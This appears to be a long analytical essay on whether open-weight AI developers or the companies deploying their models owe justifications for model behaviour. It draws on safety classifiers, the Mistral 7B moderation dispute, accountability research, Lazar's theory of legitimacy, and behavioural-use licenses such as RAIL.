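It is not clear that this argument favors the deployer. Zuckerberg wants AI agents to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", and by "a person" he means the user. The pharmacy is another company, so its customer would get the pharmacy's values in place of Meta's. That helps her only if she can go to a competitor with a different policy. If most deployers keep the default, she can't, and how many of them do is a question of fact. The argument also makes the deployer's duty heavier, because if Meta would need to explain ranking one person's values above another's,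 so would the pharmacy.

In the essay, Zuckerberg accepts that developers will put values into their models. In the passage on American leadership, he says the leading AI systems must be ones that "encode our values", and elsewhere he welcomes having several labs whose models have different values. He hopes that the number of developers will stop any one set of values from dominating.

The newsletter Platformer criticized the essay for treating safety as a question of how power is distributed instead of whether anyone can control the systems. The criticism also applies to delegation, because a deployer's choice of values matters little if the model doesn't reliably follow instructions.

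### Pressure passed up from application makers

Mensch argues that the market will deal with the worry about control. As TubeGraph summarizes the interview, he wants governments to treat AI as a product safety issue, as they have long done with other software. Regulators would press application makers to show that their products work and are safe. Application makers would then demand models that are easier to control and to verify for specific tasks, and model developers would have to supply them. He calls this "second order pressure".

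Suppose a regulator asks the pharmacy for evidence that its assistant handles dose questions properly. If the model fails to follow the system prompt one time in ten, the pharmacy can't provide that evidence. The pharmacy switches to a model that follows the prompt, and the first model's developer loses a user without the regulator ever having to deal with that developer.

Mensch contrasts this with laws that apply to a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing power. He argues that these thresholds are misdirected because they don't make any product safer, and that they favor large companies whose lawyers can influence regulators and standards bodies. Mistral competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make him wrong, and a computing threshold doesn't measure whether a pharmacy's assistant gives safe answers.

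There is some evidence for the demand he describes. In May 2026 he told AFP that customers regard it as fundamental that the model behaves as they have told it to (*Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used*, 2026). This is a seller's account of what his customers want, but it is plausible.

Still, this pressure only pushes developers to provide what deployers care about. The pharmacy wants a model it can control and test. Once it can override a default, it has little reason to ask why the developer chose it. So the pressure could produce very obedient models without any explanation of their behavior. Developers would face similar pressure to give reasons only if a regulator or many customers first demanded them from deployers, and deployers found they couldn't answer without the developer's help. People who download a model for their own use face none of this pressure.

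### Classifiers that apply the deployer's policy

Mensch added in 2023 that companies like his should give deployers the tools to put guardrails on their models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) announced one such tool, a service that sorts text into nine categories. Mistral defined the categories itself, even though it described undesirable content as "very specific to a given context", and the service didn't cover problems outside those nine.

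Shieldstral, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, has no fixed list. It is a small safety classifier of about three billion parameters, and the deployer gives it three things. The first is an instruction that sets the context and how strict to be. The second is a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The third is the content to judge, which can be a user's message, a model's answer or an image. Shieldstral computes a raw score for the word "yes" and another for the word "no", and turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

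$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

Here $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ are the raw scores. If they were 2 and 0, s would be about 0.88, which counts as a yes because it is above 0.5. The pharmacy could ask "Does this answer state a maximum dose?" and block every answer that scores above 0.5. It could change the rule by editing the question, without retraining.

The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) gives two reasons for this design. Public safety datasets divide harmful content into different categories, so no single list fits them all. And a classifier with a fixed list gives a text the same label no matter who is asking or why.

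The difficult part was teaching the model to answer the question asked instead of reacting to anything alarming. Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that each one broke a particular rule but not a closely related one. It then trained Shieldstral on each rewritten sentence twice, once with a question whose answer was "yes" and once with a related question whose answer was "no". Mistral tested the result on categories it had designed separately from those used in training. In one test pair, the correct answer for a text describing a kidnapping was "no" when the question was about deliberate physical harm.

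Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3% on this test. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that match the question and the share of matching texts that the classifier flags. The score is good for a small model, but the test used short questions and machine-written texts. A real company's policy has exceptions and hard cases, so the score may not carry over.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, under Apache 2.0 and in two sizes. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company writes that "the developer always decides what policy to use," where "developer" means the deployer. The model reads a written policy along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with that reasoning. An older kind of classifier learns only from thousands of examples that people have labeled under the policy, so it has to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

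OpenAI recommends its approach when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, a deployer has too few examples to train on, or explaining a label matters more than producing it quickly. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own definition of posts about cheating.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons through a policy, and that this reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its own recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of all computing on this kind of safety reasoning, a share that not every pharmacy will want to pay for.

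Both tools strengthen the case that deployers owe the reasons, in a way their makers don't emphasize. Once a deployer has written its policy in plain language, it could post the policy on its website, where customers could read it and object. But in their announcements, neither maker asks deployers to publish or justify their policies. Shieldstral outputs only a number. gpt-oss-safeguard gives its reasoning to the deployer, and that reasoning explains why a message falls under the policy but doesn't justify the policy itself.

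The deployer doesn't write the whole rule. What Shieldstral counts as violence depends partly on the public datasets Mistral chose, and on a language model Mistral used to remove labels that differed from the model's own. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. A deployer that adopts one unchanged is enforcing OpenAI's judgment about teenagers, and might have to refer an unhappy parent to OpenAI for the reasons.

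### Delegating is also a decision

The main objection to this view is that leaving a decision to other people is itself a decision. If a housing office let every caseworker set her own deadlines, a claimant could fairly ask the office why it did so, even though the caseworker chose the date. A developer likewise decides whether to release the weights, how much safety training to do first, and which choices to leave to deployers. Even if deployers owe the reasons for what they do with the model, the developer owes reasons for leaving those choices to them and for the decisions it made itself.

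Mistral's reasons for the arrangement go beyond context and market pressure. Mensch told AFP that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" to decide how to use the technology than the company supplying it. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said. This argument directly addresses Abiri's question about AI companies' right to set rules. It is strongest for customers like a democracy's defence ministry, which answers to elected politicians. A pharmacy chain or a casino has no such mandate, so Mensch would need a different argument for them.

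Mensch does accept one responsibility in that interview, choosing whom Mistral works with. That responsibility disappears for a model under Apache 2.0, because Mistral doesn't choose who downloads it. He also said that Mistral's guardrails stop a model from taking "unreasonable actions". Somebody at Mistral has to decide which actions are unreasonable, but AFP's report gives no examples, so Mistral's reasons for delegating are clearer than the decisions it keeps for itself.

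The gap is wider at Meta, where Zuckerberg's essay is by far the longest defense of delegation from any of these companies. He accepts in passing that there are "important legal and safety boundaries" to aligning an agent with its user, but doesn't list them. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, which Zuckerberg rightly presents as a check on his own power. But he doesn't say that Meta will publish the criteria, so a user can learn from the essay why Meta wants to decide as little as possible, but not what it did decide.

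Meta's older terms also fit poorly with the essay's view that the people closest to a use should judge it. The electric company in Burlington knows far more about its grid than Meta does, yet Meta kept that judgment for itself without saying why.

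## The view that developers still owe reasons

Deployers may well owe reasons for the rules they write, but those reasons don't explain the behavior that came with the weights. The case for asking the developer for reasons begins with that behavior.

### The argument from defaults

Post-training shapes how a model answers almost any request, including requests no deployer has thought about. The pharmacy chain may write instructions about doses and opening hours, but its customers will also ask about home remedies, a relative's drinking and whether a vaccine is worth having. The developer's training largely determines the answers to those questions. The pharmacy could have changed them, but if it never noticed how its assistant talks about vaccines, it hasn't really chosen those answers.

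Leaving out moderation doesn't free a developer from owing reasons. When reporters tested Mistral's first model, which had no moderation, it explained in seven steps how to attack a woman in the street but refused to explain how to beat one's wife and suggested a therapist, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. It seems unlikely that anyone at Mistral planned that combination. Mistral had tuned the chat version on public instruction datasets, so other people's examples may partly explain the difference. Either way, a company that built on the model would have got both answers.

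The developer also knows things about a default that nobody else can find out. Anyone can test open weights to see what the model refuses, which is a real advantage over closed models. No test will show whether a refusal was deliberate, or what the developer considered and rejected. Mistral's help pages, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, say that the company keeps its training data and "training logic" private for its open-source models as well as its commercial ones. The same report gave Mistral no points for disclosing the stages of development, the aim of each stage, or the abilities it concentrated on in post-training. (The scores are for Mistral Medium 3, but the secrecy covers both kinds.)

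This advantage has limits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn about a system's risks. Suppliers may keep the risks confidential, they may not know they have created them, or the risks may arise only when several suppliers' components interact. In the last two cases, asking the developer won't help much. It can say what it was trying to do, but that doesn't mean it can explain everything the model does.

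Another argument for this view is that many products can repeat the same model's mistakes. Suppose a model is slightly too ready to send people to a doctor. In one pharmacy that is a nuisance, but across several hundred products it means a lot of unnecessary appointments. No single deployer would see the total, since each hears only its own complaints. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how many deployers keep the defaults, which would have to be measured.

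### Responsibility placed with someone else

If developers leave a decision to others in the supply chain, someone further down has to make it. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) examines whether people who build AI see it that way, drawing on interviews with 27 of them. The participants, all but one of them men, came from eight companies ranging from startups to large multinationals, as well as three universities and six open-source projects, on four continents.

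The participants readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer goes on to make gun barrels, and said he didn't know how to prevent the harm "because I didn't make the gun". Another had built translation demonstrations out of open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the components because he hadn't written them, and he considered any bias in the translations the responsibility of the company that would eventually deploy them.

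This fits the idea that deployers should answer for a system's behavior, but people closer to the customer also passed responsibility to others. A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality services to defense clients was relieved that program managers stood between him and the users, and he wanted to be in fewer customer meetings. Participants generally believed that control over a system's effects grows as its uses narrow, yet people near the end of the chain still held someone else responsible. Widder and Nafus write that responsibility is "not to be found 'here' regardless of where 'here' is".

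They trace much of this to modularity, which means building software out of parts that people can use without knowing how each part works. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that modularity breaks up the knowledge a person would need to feel responsible. Some of the companies also treated documentation as a chore, and one participant said a contractor had written the team's first model card. A contractor who wasn't there when the team chose its training examples would have trouble explaining them.

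The sample is small and not random, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover the release of a modern open-weight chatbot. People can also be wrong about what they are responsible for. But the pattern appears in other work. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers passed the main responsibility to the user, regardless of how responsibly they otherwise behaved. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible work on AI.

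People with very different amounts of control gave much the same answer, "That's for the next person to deal with." It may be true of a particular developer, but people seem to believe it however much control they have, so a developer's sincere belief is weak evidence.

### What an indemnity transfers

Klyman thinks acceptable use policies write this habit into contracts. He argues that they move responsibility and legal liability for risky uses from the companies that develop, deploy or distribute a model to the user. His example is the indemnity clause in Meta's Llama licenses, which makes the licensee cover Meta's losses from other people's claims. If a customer's family sued Meta over an answer from the pharmacy's assistant, the pharmacy would have to pay. The clause contains no exception for an answer that came from Meta's own training.

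Klyman objects that many users can't bear the responsibility that the policy places on them. A ban on generating self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it online, but very little sense for a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for help. That person is formally breaking a rule that is supposed to protect them.

He adds that developers write these policies without input from users, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. He thinks so partly because 26 of the 30 policies he studied explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 explicitly banned harm to children or child sexual abuse material. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general, and developers may have seen no need to name such an obvious crime.

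A bigger problem in applying his argument to open weights is that "user" can mean two different parties. The pharmacy chain is the user that accepted Meta's license. It has lawyers and insurance, it can test the model before offering it to customers, and Klyman himself expects policies to have some effect on companies, which avoid legal risk. The customer, who is also a user, never saw the license and owes Meta nothing under it. So the charge of burdening people who can't cope applies best to individuals who run the model at home, and perhaps to very small businesses.

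However, an indemnity makes even a large company bear the legal costs without giving it the information to explain the model's behavior. The pharmacy could pay Meta's entire legal bill and still not know why the model answered as it did.

### The dispute over Mistral 7B

Mistral's first release shows how modest a demand for reasons can be. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (September 27, 2023), reported scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code, and told readers they could use the model "without restrictions". Mistral distributed the weights through a magnet link, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of a company's server, so it had no practical way to withdraw them.

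Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then compiled 178 questions and the model's answers. 404 Media reported, based on his list and its own tests, that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for killing one's wife.

Röttger told 404 Media that his biggest objection was that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all in its public communications. This is a narrower complaint than saying Mistral should have trained the model to refuse. "They either did not run any safety evals, or decided not to release them," he said. In his view, if Mistral meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. He thought a well-funded company releasing a model that many people would probably use had a responsibility to be open "about safety, or lack thereof". He thought this applied all the more because Mistral was presenting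 the model as an alternative to Llama 2, whose developer had made safety a central aim.

404 Media found from an archived copy of the release page that Mistral added its warning about the lack of moderation only after Röttger had posted his examples. The page still carries the original date, so a reader today would probably assume the warning had always been there.

Mensch's view that application makers should decide which questions a model refuses would be a serious answer to a demand that Mistral set stricter rules, but Röttger was asking Mistral to tell people what it had done. Mensch's position makes that disclosure more important, because a company that is supposed to add the guardrails needs to know that there aren't any.

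Mistral later gave a reason for not tuning its open models for safety. *Model weights*, a page of its documentation, explains in one sentence that the company wants users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. A deployer who reads this knows to add a filter, and a critic can argue that most deployers won't bother. But the page has no safety test results, so it answers only half of Röttger's complaint.

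### Who has to justify power

Röttger assumed, without relying on a theory, that a company in Mistral's position has a responsibility to be open. Seth Lazar, whose principle Abiri borrows, has a theory of such responsibilities. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Some power governs, meaning that people use it to "settle on, implement, and enforce the norms" by which an institution works.

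Like Abiri, Lazar doesn't think good results are enough to justify governing power. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have a right to govern. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he says this right must come from the community through democratic procedures. Citizens can't check either condition if decisions are secret, so he proposes a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to work out whether those in power are using their power properly. Anyone who governs must therefore be able to explain their decisions.

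Like the rulebook Abiri proposes, the explanation can cover a system of decisions instead of each one. People need to know which rules the system applies, what data its makers used and who was responsible. Lazar also thinks those in power owe this explanation mainly to the political community and only partly to the individual affected. This suits open-weight developers quite well, since Meta doesn't know who the pharmacy's customers are but can publish an explanation that everyone can read.

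Whether Meta governs anyone is less clear. Meta settles on and implements norms when it trains a model to refuse certain requests, but it can't enforce them on a copy that someone else has retrained. A strict reading of Lazar's definition therefore excludes such a developer.

One of Lazar's own examples, however, suggests that a toolmaker can have power without controlling individual outcomes. Courts in the United States have used a program called COMPAS to inform decisions about holding defendants before trial. Judges make those decisions, and Northpointe, the company behind the program, has no say in any particular case. Lazar nevertheless holds that Northpointe's chief executive has power over many of these decisions, because telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another could affect dozens of jurisdictions.

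COMPAS is secret and courts can't modify it, but a deployer with the right skills can modify an open-weight model such as Llama. The COMPAS example therefore supports a duty to explain defaults that deployers leave in place, including those they don't know how to change, but not a duty to explain behavior that a fine-tuner has since trained away.

The stakes also matter, because Lazar's standards are strictest where power governs people and a lot depends on it. A model's refusal to state a painkiller dose is hardly comparable to detention. But he points out that small effects can add up to a great deal of power when one company produces them on a large scale, as when a social media platform decides which posts to promote. Stricter standards might therefore apply to a very widely used open model, but not to a student's fine-tuned model with forty downloads.

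A developer that can't change copies of its model after people download them should give its reasons on release. Mistral was in this position, so a warning it published later would miss anyone who never returned to the page. If someone shows that the reasons are bad, the developer can act on the objection in its next model.

Lazar also distinguishes justifying an act, which means showing that it was permissible, from explaining it, which means saying how and why it came about. The pharmacy can justify an inherited refusal by pointing out that staff can check what else a customer is taking. That is a good reason to keep the refusal, but it isn't why the model refuses. The developer may have taken medical advice or feared being sued. The pharmacy's justification may be all the customer needs, but anyone who wants to judge the developer needs the explanation.

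### The toolmaker's reply

The man with the pipe-making equipment has a better case than the interviews suggest. A toolmaker is responsible for defects in the tool, and its users are responsible for what they do with it. Like him, a developer of open weights can't foresee or control what its customers make, and those customers can change nearly anything they dislike about the model. Widder and Nafus supply part of this argument when they criticize ethics checklists that require every engineer to foresee what everyone downstream will do.

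They suggest that upstream engineers still have some influence, though, and that we should ask what a technology makes easier or harder instead of whether its maker has full control. One participant's team had removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces in an image, into a system that identifies people. Anyone could still train such a system, but it took more work.

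The more serious problem with the reply is that pipe-making equipment has no decision about guns built into it, whereas a model's post-training can address specific subjects. When Meta set out to reduce unqualified medical advice in Llama 2, it made a decision about medicine, much as the pharmacy does when it writes a system prompt. The pharmacy can't order the same model without that decision, and removing it takes further training. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues make a related point in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, arguing that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones.

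So the reply is stronger for some developers than for others. A developer that releases a model with very little post-training is much like a toolmaker, while Meta, which gives its models safety training, is much less like one.

Even if the reply succeeds, toolmakers still have to tell buyers what they are getting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) notes that how a company releases a system and what information it provides may affect who should be responsible for which risks. A deployer can hardly take over decisions it doesn't know about. Even a pure toolmaker would therefore owe it to deployers to say whether it tuned the model for safety, what it tested and which subjects it trained the model to be careful with. It would also have to explain why it left the rest to them, as Mistral eventually did. It would not have to defend any of this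 to the general public, or give anyone reasons for a deployer's system prompt or a fine-tuner's changes.

If the reply fails for behavior a developer deliberately trained into its model, as it seems to for Meta, the developer owes more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, Meta would have to explain publicly why it made its model cautious about medical questions, and the pharmacy would have to explain why it kept that caution for a dose printed on the packet.

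## Whether private terms can justify rules: two opposing views

If Meta has to explain its model's caution and the pharmacy has to explain why it kept that caution, both need a place to do so. The license is an obvious place, because it is supposed to reach everyone who receives the weights. The licenses described so far mostly contain bans with little explanation. Some researchers think developers could do better by agreeing on common clauses that they can defend in public. Others think legislatures, rather than private companies, should decide which uses of a general-purpose technology are wrong, however carefully a company drafts its list.

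### How a behavioral-use license works

A RAIL license grants broad rights and lists the forbidden uses in an attachment. Anyone who distributes the model, even a version they have fine-tuned, must include the same bans in their own license terms.

Suppose a university lab releases a language model this way, and a startup fine-tunes it on pharmacy manuals and sells the result to the pharmacy chain. The startup may charge what it likes, but its contract with the chain must include the lab's list. The chain is then bound, at least on paper, by the rules of a lab it may never have heard of.

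The practice of passing license terms on to later users comes from "copyleft" software licenses such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). To preserve users' freedom, these let people change a program and share the result, provided they share it on the same terms. RAIL licenses use the same method to preserve limits on use. Chae and colleagues point out that the two kinds of license conflict, because the GPL forbids extra restrictions on whatever people build from the original.

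The lists of banned uses vary. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report for the United Nations University, mention bans on surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote a RAIL license for the image generator Stable Diffusion that forbids using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". If the pharmacy's model came with that clause, using it to tell a customer the maximum dose would probably breach the license, even if a pharmacist had checked the answer. Meta's policy would allow it because it bans only the unlicensed or unauthorized practice of medicine.

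### The case for shared clauses

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued for licenses with use conditions. Many organizations had published ethical guidelines for AI, which helped to set norms but were hard to enforce. Researchers were also under pressure to release their code and models so that others could check and extend their work. These licenses would let them publish and would turn some of the guidelines into legal terms.

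That is a real reason, and a user could examine it. A developer could tell someone who objects to the list, "Without it we wouldn't have released the model." Stinckwich and colleagues give this some support by crediting RAIL licenses with enabling the release of BLOOM, a large open-weight language model. The claim is hard to check, since nobody can observe what the developers would have done otherwise. Like the preamble to DeepSeek's old license, it also justifies having a list but not any particular item on it.

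Supporters of these licenses can defend the listed items by pointing to agreement among developers. Chae and colleagues compare the lists for Llama 4, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion, and all five cover harm to others, illegal conduct and deception. A rule that many groups accept has a better claim to be a shared norm than one company's preference. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because developers copy one another. DeepSeek, for instance, modeled its list on the RAIL family of licenses.

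The policies also overlap most on the rules that people least need explained, such as bans on fraud. Beyond these shared rules, Google bans sexually explicit material, DeepSeek's old license banned military use, and Stable Diffusion's license restricts medical and legal uses. A novelist, an army engineer or a pharmacist could reasonably want a justification for those restrictions.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argued that developers need to standardize these clauses, because many slightly different versions confuse users and weaken the licenses' effect. Their goal was "standardized customization", as quoted by Henderson and Lemley, rather than identical lists everywhere. Chae and colleagues summarize them as saying that restrictions should fit high-risk fields such as healthcare. For example, a developer might choose between a standard clause that bans all medical advice and one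 that allows advice a professional has reviewed. The pharmacy could recognize the clause and know what it had to do. The shared set of clauses would also be a natural place to record, once, why each one exists.

According to Chae and colleagues, Klyman proposes a stricter test, under which a restriction on conduct is defensible only if it is clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society strongly agrees that the conduct is illegitimate. A ban on child sexual abuse material passes easily, but a ban on all medical advice probably doesn't, since many people want that advice and many doctors would be glad for them to have it.

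### An Apache license with a use policy attached

Chae and colleagues have drafted a license of this kind. They start from Apache 2.0, whose terms in their view leave no room for a list of banned uses, so that a policy published next to the license is in tension with it. So they rewrite the license:

- They replace Apache's references to source code and copyrighted works with definitions of "Model" and "Output".
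- They let people use outputs to train other models, with a naming rule similar to Llama's.
- They add a section on training data and prompts.
- They add a Section 10, which requires users to follow the policy in Exhibit A and lets the licensor terminate the license immediately for a material breach.

Anyone who redistributes the model has to include a copy of the license, so the policy goes with it.

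They adopt Meta's Llama 4 policy instead of writing a new one because it "aligns well with current industry standards". This is a sensible way to get a usable draft, but it treats industry practice as the reason for the rules, and Meta's policy contains few reasons of its own. They also don't say what happens to Meta's European exclusion.

Section 10 has another gap. The licensor may act if a user is "found to be in material breach", but the draft doesn't say who makes that finding or give the user a right to an explanation or a reply. A startup that lost its license this way could read the clause it had supposedly broken and still not know why the developer thought it had broken it.

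In their scheme, the developer would publish a "safety card" alongside the license and the policy. Some of its fields would help the pharmacy a lot by showing whether the model avoids giving treatment or prescription instructions, whether it refers people to medical professionals, and whether its training used feedback from another company's model. That last field directly addresses the hidden heritage problem. The developer would report what it did and tested, but would not have to say why, except to explain any inconsistencies between the card, the policy and the license.

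### The case for leaving it to public law

Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that developers may be unable to enforce their terms because they probably don't own a copyright in their models' weights or outputs. Similarly, a dictionary publisher can't stop readers from using a word in ways it dislikes, because it doesn't own the word.

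Henderson and Lemley's conclusion about policy would matter even if courts did enforce the terms. They write that "statutory provisions, not private fiat, should distinguish between good and bad uses of AI". Legislators can get this wrong too, and Henderson and Lemley oppose proposals to ban open models. But a statute has to go through a political process under public oversight, whereas a company imposes its terms unilaterally, and they see no reason to assume those terms will match the public's interest.

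Henderson and Lemley also worry about which terms companies would enforce. Many developers forbid people to use a model's outputs to train a competing model, and Henderson and Lemley think market incentives might lead companies to enforce those clauses long before the ones against harassment or disinformation. If protection against misuse rests on contract, it depends on whether a company thinks a lawsuit is worthwhile.

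Another concern is that AI systems may become a main way people get information, and a few large companies may control most of them. Private rules would then start to work like general ones. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis, which they consider arguably harmful, particularly if it becomes widespread. A clinic can respond to one developer's ban by choosing another model, but not if every major developer adopts the ban. The call for standard clauses increases this risk, because standard clauses are meant to be widely adopted.

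They argue that terms nobody enforces still do harm. They cite the Llama 3.2 policy, which bans removing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A careful academic may drop a study of how easily the safeguards can be removed, while someone who wants to misuse the model ignores the rule. They also fear that officials and developers will believe someone can act against misuse when perhaps nobody can.

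Henderson and Lemley's argument is about who may forbid a use. A developer could accept all of it and still owe reasons for how its model behaves, because moving the bans into statutes would leave the developer's training decisions unexplained.

### What clicking "I agree" is worth

A company might answer that its terms need no public process because its users accepted them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, give reasons to doubt that this acceptance means much. They cite an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users in a large sample clicked through to the linked conditions. They also examined the online terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the agreement at any time.

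They argue that companies can use fine print to settle questions that courts and legislatures are still debating, such as who pays when an AI system's output infringes a copyright. They think better notices won't fix this because notice-and-consent schemes tend to underperform. They recommend that lawmakers void certain one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that keep using them, since even a void term can deter people from asserting their rights.

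Their evidence covers open-weight licenses only by analogy, because they studied the terms of tools and concentrated on copyright, disputes and changes to the agreement, not on lists of banned uses. The point about changes applies quite well to Llama, whose license refers to a policy on a web page without giving a date or version, but poorly to a RAIL license or the draft by Chae and colleagues, where the list is attached to the license. Someone who has downloaded the model under those terms has the text that applied that day, so the developer can't quietly rewrite it.

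Chae and colleagues take up a similar objection, that disclosures meant for consumers often fail to inform them. They answer that model cards, policies and licenses are written for technically capable developers and deployers. That answer applies better to the pharmacy chain than to someone running a model at home.

Even if every licensee read the whole license, their consent wouldn't justify its rules to the pharmacy's customer, who never saw it. She would need reasons she could accept without having signed anything, and those are harder to write than a contract.

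### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that decides which software licenses count as open source, rejects all use restrictions. Its *Open Source Definition* forbids a license to discriminate against "fields of endeavor", so an approved license can't exclude business, genetic research or weapons work. The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition*, from 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. RAIL licenses and the Llama licenses restrict use, so they meet neither definition, however sensible their restrictions may be.

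A technical developer interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues argued that open source works because people can use what they download without dealing with its owner at all. In the developer's view, even the clause "Don't break the law" spoils that, because a careful user then has to ask the owner, "Okay, which law do you mean?"

The objection matters when someone tries to apply such a clause. If an American company's license forbids unlawful use and the pharmacy is in Lyon, it is unclear whether the clause refers to French law, American law or both. The pharmacy has to obey French law anyway, but the clause would also let the company end the pharmacy's license over a legal question that a French court would normally decide.

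Henderson and Lemley care about who makes the rules, while open-source advocates object to licenses that limit what users may do, whoever makes the rules. The two complaints are compatible. An open-source advocate can consistently support a strict law on deepfakes and oppose a license clause with the same wording.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open digital tools that serve the UN's development goals, gathered experts to recommend how it should treat AI. They advised against accepting RAIL licenses because they said the licenses don't meet the OSI's definition, aren't enforceable enough and aren't suited to preventing harm. They proposed that applicants instead submit evidence of testing, a risk assessment and a guide to responsible use.

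Stinckwich and colleagues point out a weakness in this solution: the recommendations would have developers do more before release but would not replace the licenses as a way to govern what other people do with the model afterward. They also report that several public-interest groups, civil-society groups and people from developing countries support RAIL licenses as a way to put ethical commitments into practice. Their evidence comes from 20 interviews and a survey of 37 people, so it shows what people disagree about better than it shows how many hold each view. They conclude that the licenses can express expectations but should complement other forms of oversight.

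### Who takes part in writing the rules

Henderson and Lemley have the stronger argument when a company writes the license. Meta wrote its policy, and nobody voted on it. If the draft by Chae and colleagues were widely adopted, Meta's policy would govern models from developers and countries with no connection to Meta, and it would look like a neutral standard.

The defenders' best reply is that a license needn't come from a company. BigScience, the international collaboration that trained BLOOM, involved hundreds of researchers and wrote its own RAIL license. They weren't elected, but they were a broader group than one firm's lawyers and had less commercial interest. A similar process that included doctors, patients and deployers could produce standard clauses.

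However, an open process doesn't guarantee wide participation. Stinckwich and colleagues observe that deliberation over rules for public-interest AI is usually held in English and hosted by foundations and standards bodies from richer countries, and that taking part requires technical and licensing expertise. A committee drafting RAIL clauses would face this problem, as would the OSI when defining openness.

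Statutes have a version of this problem too. Congress answers to American voters, but people everywhere use American models. A user in Cambodia can't vote for the legislators whose rules shape the model she downloads, just as she can't vote for Meta's board. Her own government can still make law for her, and Henderson and Lemley's view would leave it free to do so.

Another possibility combines the two approaches. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised the option of having the government review and approve model licenses before developers release weights. Developers would still write the terms, but they would have to satisfy an official who could ask what each clause was for. This would cause delays and let an official block any open release, which most advocates of open weights would find worse than a bad license.

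### Whether the people affected can object

Someone who thinks a statute is wrong can lobby against it, vote against the people who passed it, or challenge it in court. In the United States, courts may strike down a law that bans protected speech, but they don't apply the same standard to a company's ban on that speech.

The usual remedy for someone who objects to a license is to use a different model. Defenders of private terms can fairly say that switching between open-weight models is easier than escaping almost any law. A clinic that dislikes a ban on medical advice can download an Apache-licensed model the same afternoon, but it can't choose another medical licensing board. This argument depends on good models with different terms being available, so it is hard to reconcile with wanting every developer to adopt the same clauses.

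Complaining sometimes works as well. Henderson and Lemley describe a term from Midjourney, a closed image generator, which warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You" to collect any money it cost the company. Researchers studying whether image models reproduced copyrighted work raised concerns that the term would deter such studies, and Midjourney removed it. Midjourney had no duty to answer them, but it had some reason to listen to these specialists, and a pharmacy's customer would have less luck complaining.

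The draft license is also weakest on this point in its treatment of research. Chae and colleagues argue that clear rules help researchers by establishing "explicit boundaries and safe harbors", meaning protection for people who test a model in good faith. But the Llama 4 policy they adopt contains the same ban on removing safety measures that Henderson and Lemley criticize in Llama 3.2, and their Section 10 has no research exception. They could fix this by adding one sentence. Without it, a researcher who wanted to study how the safeguards fail would have to ask the licensor for permission, and the draft doesn't oblige the licensor to reply.

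### Where legislatures have not acted

Supporters of licenses have a stronger case when the law is slow. In November 2022 the developer of Stable Diffusion released version 2 under a license that banned using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". People used open image models to make fake sexual images of real people anyway. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, became law in May 2025, two and a half years after the license had prohibited this kind of use.

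Henderson and Lemley can reply that the rule did little in that time. They know of no developer that went to court over such a clause. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that had adapted open models to produce these images. The suit relied on a California statute on unfair business practices, which wasn't written for AI. So public law could be used against these operators even before the new statute, though only after many people had been hurt.

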